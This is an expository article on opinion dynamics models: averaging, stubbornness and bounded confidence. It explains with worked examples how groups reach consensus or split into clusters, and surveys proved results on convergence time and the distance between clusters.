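# Opinion dynamics: bounded confidence, polarisation and the design of interacting agents

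## Averaging models and the puzzle of lasting disagreement

Opinion dynamics is the study of how the opinions in a group change as its members influence one another. Researchers write down a rule for how one person responds to the opinions of others, apply it repeatedly to everybody, and see whether the group comes to agree, breaks up into clusters or splits into two opposed halves. The first models came from social psychology in the 1950s, and statisticians, sociologists, physicists and control engineers have since added their own. Engineers also use some of the same rules to make robots and sensors agree on a value and, more recently, to organise groups of language models.

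### Opinions, rules and outcomes

In most of these models, an opinion is a number, usually between 0 and 1 or between -1 and 1, that represents the position of an agent (a person or anything else that takes part). The number can mean different things. In *Models of Social Influence*, Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) give the example of driving, where an opinion might be the speed somebody thinks is right for a highway, the speed they believe other people drive at, or the speed they drive at themselves. An agent can also hold a list of numbers, one for each issue.

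An update rule is the formula that turns the group's present opinions into its next ones. In some models all agents revise at once; in others, as Grabisch and Rusinowska (2021) explain in *A Survey on Nonstrategic Models of Opinion Dynamics*, only one agent or a small subset does so at each step. The influence network shows who pays attention to whom. Its links can run one way, as when a reader follows a columnist who has never heard of them, and each link has a weight.

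The outcome is consensus if all agents end with the same opinion, fragmentation if they end in several clusters, each with its own opinion, and polarisation if they end in two opposed camps. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) identifies nine meanings that authors have given to "polarisation", and adds that each can describe either a state (the group is polarised) or a process (the group is becoming more polarised).

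Two measures are enough for most purposes. The variance is the average squared distance of the agents from the group's mean opinion. The gap between camps is the distance between the mean opinions of the two camps. If five agents start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, their variance is 0.138. The three low agents average 0.2 and the two high ones 0.9, so the gap is 0.7. Five agents spaced evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of 0.125, which is almost as large, but they form no camps. Variance alone therefore cannot distinguish a split group from a scattered one. This matters because some papers use "polarization" to mean variance or something close to it. *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations* (2023), for instance, defines it as the sum of squared distances from the mean.

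### The French-DeGroot rule

In the simplest update rule, each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions it hears, its own included:

x(t+1) = Wx(t)

Here x(t) is the list of all opinions in round t, and W is a table whose entry w_ij is the weight agent i gives to agent j. No weight is negative, and each row sums to one. Equivalently, in each round agent i's opinion changes by the sum of its moves towards the other agents, where the move towards agent j covers a share w_ij, the peer weight, of the distance between them.

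Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace the rule to two separate problems. The social psychologist John French wanted to measure social power (a person's ability to sway a group), and in 1956 he described agents who move to the unweighted mean of the opinions displayed to them. French stated conditions for agreement without proof; the mathematician Frank Harary later corrected and proved them. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot considered how experts who each have their own probabilities for the same events could agree on common ones. DeGroot's version allows any weights, and no expert has to know the opinions of the whole panel.

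Averaging leads to agreement partly because the range of opinions, from lowest to highest, can shrink or stay the same but never widen. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged or fall below the smallest, so after each round the highest opinion in the group is no higher than before and the lowest is no lower.

Opinions converge to consensus if every agent gives some weight to its own opinion and can influence every other agent, directly or through intermediaries. In a group of n agents, the lowest opinion then affects every agent's opinion within n-1 rounds. After those rounds, every opinion is below the old maximum, because each now includes some of the old minimum. By the same reasoning, every opinion is above the old minimum. The range of opinions has shrunk by at least a fixed fraction, which depends on the weights and not on the opinions. Every further n-1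 rounds shrink it by at least the same fraction, so it approaches zero.

With equal weights, the five agents from above agree after one round. Each gives a weight of one fifth to everybody, so they all move to the mean, 0.48, and stay there.

When weights are unequal, agents take longer to agree and some have more influence on the result. Proskurnikov and Tempo take an example from French's model in which three agents stand in a line. The two at the ends divide their weight equally between themselves and the middle agent, who gives a third to each of the three. If the middle agent starts at 1 and the others at 0, the opinions are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.50 after one round and 0.42, 0.44 and 0.42 after two. They converge to 3/7, or about 0.43, while the plain average of the starting opinions is 0.33. An agent's social power is the share its starting opinion has in the result, which here is three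 sevenths for the middle agent and two sevenths for each of the others, whatever opinions they start with.

A group can reach consensus without every agent influencing every other. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that if all agents keep some weight on their own opinions, opinions always settle, and they settle on a consensus whenever at least one agent's influence reaches all the others, directly or through other agents. Without that self-weight, opinions may never settle. For example, two agents who start at 0 and 1 and simply adopt each other's opinion will swap them for ever. A group in which two parts ignore each other will generally end with two opinions. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, give an example of four agents who form two closed pairs, each of which agrees internally but generally not with the other.

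### Abelson's question

In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson studied a continuous-time relative of the French-DeGroot rule, together with some nonlinear extensions, and found that the models kept producing consensus. Field studies of divided communities, however, had found two camps. Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" for a model to produce that two-peaked pattern. The puzzle is why disagreement lasts if influence always draws people together.

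Lasting disagreement is hard to explain in these models because weakening the agents' influence on each other does not preserve it. If each agent puts 0.999 of its weight on its own present opinion, that opinion still moves a thousandth of the way towards the weighted average of the others' opinions at each step, and nothing pulls it back. Friedkin (2015), in *The Problem of Social Control and Coordination of Complex Systems in Sociology*, makes the general point that two agents who influence each other, directly or through a chain of other agents, converge on exact agreement as long as each puts less than all of its weight on itself.

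Averaging models can produce lasting disagreement if the network is split into disconnected groups. But real social networks are usually densely connected, as *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) points out, so missing links can hardly account for most disagreement. Disagreement can also last if a few agents listen to nobody. A single such agent who reaches everybody else brings the whole group to its own opinion. Two who differ will never agree, and the rest settle somewhere between them. For example, an agent who gives a third of its weight to each of the two and a third to itself ends exactly halfway. Friedkin regards such cases as too easy. The problem worth solving is how a group can still end in two clusters when everybody influences everybody else at least indirectly.

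### Stubbornness as an answer

Noah Friedkin, a sociologist, and Eugene Johnsen, a mathematician, had supplied the best-known answer a quarter of a century earlier. In the model that Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) set out in *Social influence and opinions*, the conditions that formed people's first opinions go on acting on them throughout the discussion. In its usual form the rule reads

x(t+1) = λWx(t) + (1-λ)x(0)

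where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the agents' susceptibility to one another. The remainder, 1-λ, is their stubbornness: the weight each agent keeps on its own initial opinion in every round. With λ = 1 the rule is French-DeGroot again, and with λ = 0 nobody moves. In the full version each agent has its own λ.

The anchor differs from a large self-weight because it stays fixed. Later authors have interpreted it in several ways. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) treats x(0) as a private, "innate" opinion that never changes, and x(t) as the opinion the agent expresses in public. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that the anchor could also come from the mass media, and so need not match the agent's first opinion. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) keeps the original reading, with agents who defend their starting positions while they talk.

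With equal weights and λ = 0.5, each of the same five agents moves to a point halfway between the group's mean and its own starting opinion. The agent at 0 moves to 0.24, and the agent at 1.0 moves to 0.24 + 0.50 = 0.74. The mean of the five new opinions is still 0.48, so the next round leaves every opinion unchanged and the group has settled.

| | Opinions | Width of range | Variance | Gap between camps |
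|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.138 | 0.70 |
| French-DeGroot, equal weights | all at 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, equal weights, λ = 0.5 | 0.24, 0.34, 0.44, 0.64, 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.034 | 0.35 |

For other weights the resting point follows from setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) and solving, which gives

x(∞) = (1-λ)(I - λW)⁻¹x(0)

with I the identity matrix. Written out as a series, this is (1-λ) times the sum of x(0), λWx(0), λ²W²x(0) and so on. An agent's final opinion thus contains its own initial opinion with weight 1-λ, then the initial opinions of those it listens to, discounted by λ, then those of the people they listen to, discounted by λ², and so on outwards. The weights sum to one. Every final opinion is therefore an average of initial opinions, and since agents in different places average differently, they end with different opinions.

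Consensus becomes the exception, because the group can agree only if all its stubborn members started with the same opinion. If the group settled on a single opinion c, an agent with any stubbornness would have to satisfy c = λc + (1-λ)x_i(0), which is possible only if it started at c. Hegselmann and Krause list this result among the main facts about the model. They also repeat an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four agents start at 25, 25, 75 and 85. The third is wholly stubborn, and the others have stubbornness between 0.2 and 0.3. The four finish at 60, 60, 75 and 75. If the other three had not been stubborn, the third agent would have drawn everybody to 75.

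The model does not move camps apart, at least with equal weights, because every distance between two agents ends at 1-λ times its initial value. In the example, the gap between camps falls from 0.70 to 0.35. *Towards Consensus* (2022) shows more generally that when influence in a network is mutual, the final opinions are a contraction of the initial ones, because connected agents only attract each other.

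One-sided influence loosens this constraint somewhat. In a group of four, two wholly stubborn agents hold opinions 0 and 1, and two fully susceptible agents start at 0.4 and 0.6. Each susceptible agent gives 0.9 of its weight to the nearer stubborn agent and 0.1 to the other susceptible one. The susceptible agents end near 0.09 and 0.91, which widens the gap between the two camps' average opinions from 0.6 to about 0.9. But no opinion can move beyond 0 or 1, because the final opinions are still averages of the initial ones.

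Friedkin went further and showed that stubbornness can split a single cluster of opinions into two. The simulation used 1,000 agents on a random connected network, whose initial opinions followed a bell curve, and varied only which agents were stubborn. Stubborn agents at both extremes did not polarise the group. Two peaks appeared when stubbornness was greatest near the mean and faded with distance from it. Agents far from the mean moved most of the way toward it, while those at a middling distance moved less, so both ended up with similar opinions. This produced one cluster on each side of the agents near the mean, who moved little. The result meets Abelson's challenge as Friedkin frames it. It is unclear whether people are stubborn in this way, and Friedkin grants that social psychology offers no reliable guide to when one pattern of stubbornness or another will hold.

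Friedkin cites hundreds of small-group trials in which the model's predictions corresponded well to people's final opinions. Researchers recorded participants' opinions before and after a discussion and asked them how open to influence they had been. Such experiments also show that people's final opinions usually fall within the range of their group's initial opinions.

Still, models with stubborn agents explain lasting disagreement mostly by assuming it from the start. The final opinions are a blend of the initial ones, so a group that starts in agreement stays in agreement. Flache and colleagues read Abelson as asking how differences can grow, and they find averaging models inadequate to answer that question, even with stubborn agents. They also ask how clusters can survive in a dense network when no agent stays attached to its initial opinion.

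Both demands lead modellers to change the assumption that people always move towards others' opinions. *Towards Consensus* acknowledges that meeting a very different opinion may have no effect, or may even strengthen the opinion a person already holds. The first possibility leads to models in which agents ignore anyone whose opinion differs from their own by more than a certain amount, called the confidence bound. The second leads to models in which agents move away from opinions they reject, or grow more extreme as like-minded peers reinforce them, so the group can end up further apart than it began.

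## How ignoring distant opinions produces clusters

Axelrod's (1997) model of culture was the forerunner of models that use a confidence bound. *The Dissemination of Culture* placed agents on a grid and gave each one a list of features, such as language, religion and style of dress, with one of several possible traits for each. The more traits two neighbours share, the more likely one is to copy a further trait from the other. The basic case, which the online tutorial *Model 10* re-creates, has five features with ten possible traits each, so two neighbours with random traits have nothing in common about 59% of the time. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* explains that change stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. Several cultures can therefore survive side by side even though every interaction makes two agents more alike. Fewer survive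 when there are more features, since neighbours are then more likely to have something in common, and more survive when each feature has more possible traits.

### Two rules with a cut-off

Bounded-confidence models apply a similar idea to numerical opinions, but replace Axelrod's sliding scale with a cut-off, the confidence bound ε. Two groups of researchers independently developed such a rule.

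Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, were working on a European project about farmers and environmental policy. In their rule, which most authors now call the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule, two randomly chosen agents meet at each step. If their opinions differ by ε or more, nothing happens. If the difference is smaller, each agent moves a fraction μ of the distance towards the other:

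x_i → x_i + μ(x_j - x_i)

x_j → x_j + μ(x_i - x_j)

The fraction μ lies between 0 and 0.5, and at 0.5 the two agents meet halfway. The peer weight is μ inside the confidence bound and zero outside it. Because both agents move the same distance in opposite directions, the mean opinion of the group never changes.

Deffuant and colleagues reason that people whose opinions are too far apart "do not even bother to discuss", whether from lack of understanding, conflicting interests or social pressure. In *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2001) also interpret ε as a measure of agents' uncertainty. Each agent listens only to opinions within its own range of uncertainty.

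In the rule of Hegselmann and Krause, all agents revise at once. Each one collects every opinion that differs from its own by no more than ε, its own included, and adopts the plain mean:

x_i(t+1) = mean of all x_j(t) for which |x_j(t) - x_i(t)| ≤ ε

Each round of this model is French-DeGroot averaging on a network that links only agents with similar opinions. But the links change as the opinions do, so a group that starts out connected can split into separate clusters. Weisbuch and colleagues suggest that simultaneous revision suits a panel of experts who meet repeatedly. Their own rule better fits a population whose members meet by chance, one pair at a time.

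### The five agents again

Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, what happens to the five agents at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 depends on ε.

| Round | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 1.00 | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.35, 0.73, 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.37, 0.66, 0.82 |
| 3 | no change | 0.38, 0.38, 0.47, 0.47, 0.62 |
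| 4 | no change | all at 0.464 |

With ε = 0.25, the agents at 0.4 and 0.8 ignore each other, so the group is split in two from the start. After two rounds opinions stop changing, with three agents at 0.2 and two at 0.9. The gap between the camps is still 0.70, whereas the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with λ = 0.5 cut it to 0.35. Agreement within each camp lowers the variance only from 0.138 to 0.118.

With ε = 0.45, the agents at 0.4 and 0.8 do take each other's opinions into account, which connects the two halves of the group. The whole group agrees by the fourth round.

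Every value of ε from 0.2 up to just under 0.4 produces the same two clusters by the same steps. At ε = 0.4, the distance between those two agents, the group reaches consensus instead. Kurz (2025), in *Equivalent bounded confidence processes*, proves that for any given starting opinions, the process changes at only finitely many values of ε.

The consensus at 0.464 is lower than the initial mean of 0.48 because two agents who hear each other can give each other different weights, and those with fewer peers move further. In the first round, the agent at 1.0 hears only one other opinion, gives it half the weight and moves down by 0.10. The agent at 0.8 hears two others and gives each a third, so the agent at 1.0 pulls it up by only 0.067. Over all the pairs, the downward moves slightly outweigh the upward ones, so the mean drops to 0.477 after one round, 0.470 after two and 0.464 after three.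 As Lorenz (2007) notes in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, the mean is guaranteed to stay the same only if the starting opinions are symmetric around it. With ε = 0.25 it stayed at 0.48 because each of the two separate groups happened to be symmetric.

The Deffuant-Weisbuch rule leaves the same group more divided. With ε again at 0.25 and μ at 0.5, the two high agents end at 0.9 as before, but the three low ones can no longer all agree. If the agents at 0 and 0.2 meet first, both move to 0.1, and the agent at 0.4 is then 0.3 away and out of reach. If the agents at 0.2 and 0.4 meet first, both move to 0.3, and the agent at 0 is out of reach. Either way, the group ends in three clusters, one of which is a single agent. The low agents have a better chance of agreeing if they move less at each meeting. With μ = 0.2, a first meeting between the agents at 0 and 0.2 takes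 them only to 0.04 and 0.16, so the agent at 0.4 is still within reach of one of them.

### How a connected group splits

Weisbuch and colleagues point out that clusters formed even in initially undivided populations, where a chain of agents with similar opinions linked any two agents, however far apart.

A small example under the Hegselmann-Krause rule shows how this can happen. Hegselmann and Krause note that five agents spaced exactly ε apart reach consensus, while six do not. With six agents and ε = 0.2, the opinions develop as follows:

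| Round | Opinions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.23, 0.29, 0.42, 0.58, 0.71, 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.31, 0.31, 0.38, 0.62, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 6 | three agents at 0.33, three at 0.67 |

The outermost agents move first, because they hear opinions on one side only. The two in the middle hear one neighbour on each side and hardly move. By round 4, the lowest agent has come within 0.2 of the third. The third agent now hears two opinions below its own and one above, so it drops from 0.42 to 0.38. The other middle agent rises from 0.58 to 0.62. They are now 0.24 apart, so they stop hearing each other and the chain breaks permanently.

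Hegselmann and Krause observed the same sequence in a simulation with ε = 0.2 and 50 agents whose opinions were evenly spaced at the start. The ends of the opinion range moved inwards and became crowded, the crowded regions then drew in agents from the thinly populated middle, and the group split in the sixth round. If the starting opinions are random, some regions are crowded by chance from the start, and these cause additional splits.

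For the pairwise rule, Weisbuch and colleagues give an equation that expresses the tendency to clump directly. It holds when ε is small. If ρ is the density of agents at opinion x, then

∂ρ/∂t = -(ε³/2) μ(1-μ) ∂²(ρ²)/∂x²

An equation for ordinary diffusion, such as ink spreading in water, has a plus sign on the right and flattens any peak. With the minus sign, peaks grow and the valleys between them empty, so any small unevenness in the initial opinions is enough to start a cluster. In the equation, μ only changes the speed of the process, which may explain why it has little effect on the number of clusters. In the simulations of Deffuant and colleagues, μ did affect which cluster each agent joined. When agents moved in large steps, two who started with nearly the same opinion could end in different clusters, whereas with steps a tenth as large, agents generally joined the nearest cluster.

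### How many clusters form

Most simulations start with opinions spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Hegselmann and Krause ran their rule with 625 agents that started this way. With ε = 0.01, the agents ended with 38 different opinions. With ε = 0.15 they formed two camps, and with ε = 0.25 they reached consensus. All three runs settled within 15 rounds.

Under the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule, the number of clusters is roughly the whole-number part of 1/(2ε), which gives two clusters for ε = 0.2 and five for ε = 0.1. Deffuant and colleagues reason that a cluster absorbs opinions up to about ε on either side of it, so it occupies a stretch of width 2ε, and 1/(2ε) such stretches fit between 0 and 1. The estimate agreed with their simulations of 1,000 agents, run 250 times for each value of ε. They did not count small groups near 0 and 1, each a few percent of the population.

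Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner (2003), in *Bifurcations and Patterns in Compromise Processes*, replaced the individual agents with a density, as if the population were infinitely large, and calculated how it changes over time with μ = 0.5. This removes the element of chance and makes even very small clusters visible. The result is a bifurcation diagram, which plots the positions of the final clusters against the confidence bound. Ben-Naim and colleagues fix the bound at 1 and vary the width of the initial opinions. Converted to opinions between 0 and 1, as in Lorenz's version of the diagram, the first changes are these:

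| As ε falls below | Change in the final clusters |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | a tiny cluster appears near each end, beside the large one in the centre |
| 0.27 | the central cluster splits into two large ones |
| 0.22 | a new central cluster appears, tiny at first |
| 0.15 | a tiny cluster appears on either side of the central one |
| 0.12 | the central cluster splits again, which makes four large clusters |

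The same cycle then repeats at ever shorter intervals of ε. When there are many clusters, neighbouring large ones are about 2.155ε apart, slightly more than the spacing assumed in the rough estimate. This figure comes from numerical calculation, and Lorenz cautions that nobody has proved that the pattern continues so regularly.

Simulations with a limited number of agents largely agree with the diagram but miss the smallest clusters. In *The charm of independent voters* (2025), 1,000 agents typically form two clusters for ε between 0.18 and 0.27, and three at 0.15. The central cluster splits at the upper limit. The lower limit is below 0.22, presumably because the new central cluster is at first too small to show up among 1,000 agents. Most of the tiny clusters are even smaller. Ben-Naim and colleagues calculated that a typical one has roughly one member for every 7,000 in a large cluster,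 although those at the two ends are about ten times that size.

The Hegselmann-Krause rule produces fewer clusters for the same ε (two instead of three at 0.15, for example), and in Lorenz's diagram it produces no tiny clusters near the ends. But lowering ε does not always produce more clusters. Just below the value at which consensus breaks down, the population forms two large clusters with a tiny one between them. At still lower values of ε, consensus returns, though it takes a very long time to form. The longest of Lorenz's calculations needed 21,431 rounds. *Opinion Dynamics* describes the transition from fragmentation to consensus as irregular.

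Consensus can return because a few agents in the middle can connect groups that are too far apart to influence each other directly. Suppose 500 agents are at 0.35, another 500 are at 0.65 and a single agent is at 0.5, with ε = 0.15. The middle agent influences both groups, but in the first round it moves each inwards by only 0.0003. After about 350 rounds, the groups are within 0.15 of each other, and in the next round all the agents agree. A simulation that stops when opinions are barely moving would record two clusters. Lorenz suspects that an earlier study missed the return of consensus for this reason.

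All these results depend on starting with uniformly distributed opinions. Lorenz wrote in 2007 that nearly every study had started this way, and that the effect of other initial distributions was the most important open problem for mathematical analysis.

### What counts as consensus

Published values for the ε needed for consensus differ widely, partly because the two rules differ and partly because researchers define consensus differently. Weisbuch and colleagues report a single cluster for ε above 0.3 under the pairwise rule. Fortunato (2004), in *Universality of the Threshold for Complete Consensus for the Opinion Dynamics*, puts the threshold for that rule at 0.5. The results are compatible because Fortunato required every agent to hold the same opinion, to within a billionth. In runs with 10,000 agents, this practically never happened for ε up to about 0.46 and always happened above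 0.5. Slightly below 0.5, all but a few agents, and sometimes all but one, were in one cluster.

Fortunato explains the threshold of 0.5 with a simple argument. Agents near 0 can interact with opinions up to ε, so the lowest cluster tends to form around ε/2 and, by symmetry, the highest around 1 - ε/2. These clusters are 1 - ε apart. If ε is above 0.5, this distance is less than ε, so they merge in the centre. The merged cluster, at 0.5, can interact with every opinion between 0 and 1 and eventually absorbs all the remaining agents. If ε is below 0.5, an agent still close to 0 or 1 after the central opinions have converged is too far away to interact with them. Fortunato does not regard this as a rigorous proof and relies on the simulations.

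Ben-Naim and colleagues estimate how many agents get left behind in this way. In their units the confidence bound is 1 and opinions run from -Δ to Δ, so that Δ = 1/(2ε), and stragglers first appear when Δ exceeds 1 by a small amount δ. Each outer strip initially holds about δ agents. They leave it as they meet partners nearer the centre, so about δe^(-t) remain after time t. Meanwhile the width of the central group shrinks as e^(-t/2), and the remaining agents lose contact with the group when its width falls to about δ. At that time e^(-t) is about δ², which leaves about δ × δ² = δ³ agents in the strip. With ε = 0.46, δ is about 0.09 and δ³ about 0.0007. In a population of 10,000 that is a few agents, which fits Fortunato's finding that complete consensus was rare there.

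The definition matters much less for the Hegselmann-Krause rule. Fortunato (2004), in *On the Consensus Threshold for the Opinion Dynamics of Krause-Hegselmann*, again required complete agreement and found the threshold between 0.195 and 0.202. The populations had 5,000 and 10,000 agents, who could all hear one another and revised their opinions one at a time. Each agent hears every opinion within its reach whenever it revises, so agents near the ends are not left behind for lack of suitable encounters.

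| Rule | What counts as consensus | Threshold for ε | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deffuant-Weisbuch | every agent in one cluster | 0.50 | Fortunato |
| Deffuant-Weisbuch | one large cluster, tiny ones ignored | about 0.27 | Lorenz; Ben-Naim and colleagues |
| Hegselmann-Krause | every agent in one cluster | 0.195 to 0.202 | Fortunato |
| Hegselmann-Krause | one cluster in a density calculation | about 0.19 | Lorenz |

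The difference between the rules is large if consensus must include every agent (0.5 against 0.2) and modest if stragglers are ignored (0.27 against 0.19). *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks* (2025) defines consensus differently, using a measure of cluster size that equals 1 when all agents agree and treating 90% as consensus.

Even the 0.19 is approximate, since an earlier density calculation gave about 0.22. Lorenz offers two possible reasons for the difference. The earlier study treated time as continuous, and it divided the opinions into 1,000 bins where Lorenz used 1,001. With an odd number of bins, everybody in the central bin has to move together, whereas an even number splits the central group between two bins that can drift apart, making consensus harder to reach.

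The threshold can also depend on who can hear whom. Fortunato found that it rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 for the Hegselmann-Krause rule on several networks where each agent has only a few neighbours, however large the population. For the pairwise rule, it was 0.5 on every network tested. With few neighbours, hearing them all at once is not very different from meeting them one by one.

### Lasting clusters, but no growing extremes

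Both rules produce lasting disagreement in a population where anybody can influence anybody else and no agent is stubborn. This meets one of the two requirements that the averaging models had failed to meet. Bernardo, Altafini and colleagues (2024) observe in *Bounded confidence opinion dynamics* that disagreement in linear models usually reflects the structure of the network, not the initial opinions. Under these two rules, by contrast, the opinions themselves determine who stops listening to whom. Redner (2018), in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, compares the resulting clusters to the parties in some multiparty parliaments, each in its own echo chamber.

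Bounded confidence does no better than plain averaging at explaining how differences can grow. Agents still move only by averaging, so the range of opinions can never widen. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, a group whose opinions all lie within ε of each other reaches consensus in one round. The six agents above end in two camps whose means are 0.33 apart, whereas the means of the two halves of the group were 0.60 apart at the start.

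A camp's average opinion can shift outwards a little, since the Hegselmann-Krause rule does not preserve the mean. Three agents at 0, one at 0.2 and one at 0.4, with ε = 0.2, settle at 0.105, which is below their initial mean of 0.12 but above the lowest starting opinion of 0. The rule keeps agents in their original order, so the lowest camp always includes the agent who started lowest, and it cannot end below that agent's first opinion. A population that starts between 0.3 and 0.7 may well divide into two camps if ε is small enough, but both will stay within that range.

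## What has been proved about bounded confidence

Under the French-DeGroot rule the weights never change, so each round multiplies the opinions by the same table W, and standard algebra shows where they end up. Under bounded confidence the weights depend on the opinions and can change abruptly. If two agents are exactly ε apart, moving one slightly further away makes them ignore each other, which can change the rest of the process. The proofs therefore rely on properties that hold no matter who listens to whom. Most assume that all agents share one value of ε and that each opinion is a single number.

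### Order, gaps and averages

Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, agents never overtake one another. If two agents hold different opinions, anyone whom only the lower agent hears is below everyone they both hear, and anyone whom only the higher agent hears is above them. The lower agent's new opinion is therefore at most the mean of the opinions they both hear, and the higher agent's is at least that mean. If they hear nobody in common, everyone the lower agent hears is below everyone the higher agent hears, so the lower agent stays lower. Two agents who hold the same opinion hear the same people, so they always stay together.

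The Deffuant-Weisbuch rule can change the order of agents' opinions. If agents at 0 and 0.2 interact and both move to their midpoint, 0.1, the first passes a third agent at 0.05.

Under both rules, a gap wider than ε between neighbouring opinions never closes. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, the agent just below the gap hears nobody above itself, so it can only stay or move down, and the agent just above can only stay or move up. *The Bounded Confidence Model Of Opinion Dynamics* (2010) gives the matching argument for pairwise meetings: two agents on the same side of a gap move towards each other, so the one nearer the gap never moves closer to the other side. Once a population has split, each part can be studied separately.

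The pairwise rule keeps the group's mean opinion fixed, so any consensus it produces is at the initial mean, which need not happen under the Hegselmann-Krause rule. The fixed mean also helps explain why opinions settle under the pairwise rule. Whenever two agents a distance d apart compromise, the variance of a group of n falls by 2μ(1-μ)d²/n. Variance cannot fall below zero, so compromises over any noticeable distance must eventually stop.

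### Why the group rule stops, and how soon

In the pairwise model, opinions usually approach their final values without reaching them. With μ = 0.2, for example, each meeting leaves two agents 60% as far apart as before, so the distance never falls to zero. The Hegselmann-Krause process stops after finitely many rounds, because agents who are all within ε of each other, and of nobody else, adopt the same mean in the next round.

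To show that every group reaches this stage, Bernardo and colleagues follow the lowest agent that still hears an opinion different from its own. Within two rounds, more agents come to share its exact opinion, or everybody it hears comes to agree with it, or it rises by more than ε/(2n²). The first two events can happen only a limited number of times, since agents who agree never part. The rises cannot add up to more than v, the initial width of the range of opinions. This limits the number of rounds to

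2(n - 1 + ⌈2n²v/ε⌉)

where the brackets mean rounding up. In a connected group, v can be almost n times ε, so the limit grows as n³. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had reached a cubic limit, 4n³ + 2n, in 2013. If opinions stay between 0 and 1 and ε is fixed, the limit grows only as n².

These are worst-case guarantees, and typical runs are far shorter. The formula gives an upper limit of about 10.4 million rounds for 625 agents and ε = 0.15, but Hegselmann and Krause's simulation with these values settled within 15 rounds.

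Examples that take very long to settle are hard to find when opinions lie on a line. Peter Hegarty's 2017 talk *Opinion Dynamics* describes a chain of n agents spaced exactly ε apart. Every five rounds, a group of three breaks off at each end, until at most five agents are left in the middle, so the opinions stop changing after about 5n/6 rounds.

In 2015, Edvin Wedin and Hegarty found an arrangement that takes on the order of n² rounds to converge. It is shaped like a dumbbell, with a chain of single agents about ε apart and n agents stacked at each end. Agents in a stack give nearly all their weight to one another, so the stacks move inwards very slowly and stay connected to the chain. This movement passes from neighbour to neighbour along the chain, much as heat spreads along a rod. The proof compares the process to a random walk along the chain, which needs about n² steps to cover n links.

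The worst-case convergence time for opinions on a line therefore grows at a rate somewhere between n² and n³. The 2025 overview *Opinion Dynamics* still gives these two exponents. Another cubic upper bound from 2013, 3n³ + n by Soheil Mohajer and Behrouz Touri, improves only the constants. In his talk, Hegarty asks whether order n² steps are always enough.

### The distance between clusters

Clusters more than ε apart can coexist, but large populations that start with uniformly distributed opinions usually end with clusters about twice that far apart. Vincent Blondel, Julien Hendrickx and John Tsitsiklis, who drew attention to this pattern in 2007, put the typical distance at roughly 2.2ε.

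In 2009 they offered a partial explanation based on stability. They call a final arrangement stable if one extra agent of negligible weight, placed at any opinion, changes the other agents' final opinions only negligibly. Suppose the newcomer hears two clusters a distance D apart, a heavy one of weight W and a light one of weight w. It moves to their weighted average, which is DW/(W + w) away from the light cluster. If that is more than ε, the newcomer loses contact with the light cluster and joins the heavy one. Otherwise it continues to hear both and, however little it weighs, eventually draws them together. Leaving borderline cases aside, an arrangement is stable exactly when every two clusters satisfy

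D > ε(1 + w/W)

Two equal clusters must be 2ε apart, while a cluster a tenth as heavy as its neighbour needs a distance of only 1.1ε.

The six evenly spaced agents from the previous section, with ε = 0.2, ended in two clusters of three at 0.33 and 0.67, about 1.7ε apart. This arrangement is unstable. If a seventh agent arrives at 0.5, it hears both clusters, and all seven agree three rounds later.

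Small groups can stop in unstable arrangements. Blondel and colleagues conjectured that large populations almost never do. This is plausible because a large population is likely to have a few agents left between clusters that are too close, and these agents would cause the clusters to merge. Even if the conjecture is true, it sets only a minimum distance between clusters and does not explain why they are not much further apart.

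Dey, Etesami and Gopalan (2025), in *The 2R-Conjecture for the Hegselmann–Krause Model*, tried to determine the average distance between final clusters by placing infinitely many agents at random along an infinite line. Their theorem gives λ/(2λ + 1) final clusters per stretch of length ε, where λ is the average number of agents in such a stretch. The average distance would then approach 2ε as λ grows.

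The formula cannot be correct for every density, although the theorem states that it is. If λ = 0.1 and agents are placed independently, gaps wider than ε divide them into 0.090 groups per stretch. Such gaps never close, so there must be at least 0.090 clusters per stretch, but the formula gives 0.083. The proof must therefore contain a mistake, and it is unclear whether the result for dense populations survives it. Dey and colleagues also make a stronger conjecture that, in the dense limit, clusters are equally large and exactly 2ε apart, but they support it only with simulations.

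### Opinions on several issues

When opinions cover several issues, agents no longer have an order, and separated groups can reconnect. Suppose ε = 1 and three agents hold the opinions (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.9) on two issues. The first two hear each other, but the third is about 1.03 from both, so it hears nobody. After one round the first two are at (0.5, 0), which is 0.9 from the third, and in the next round all three agree.

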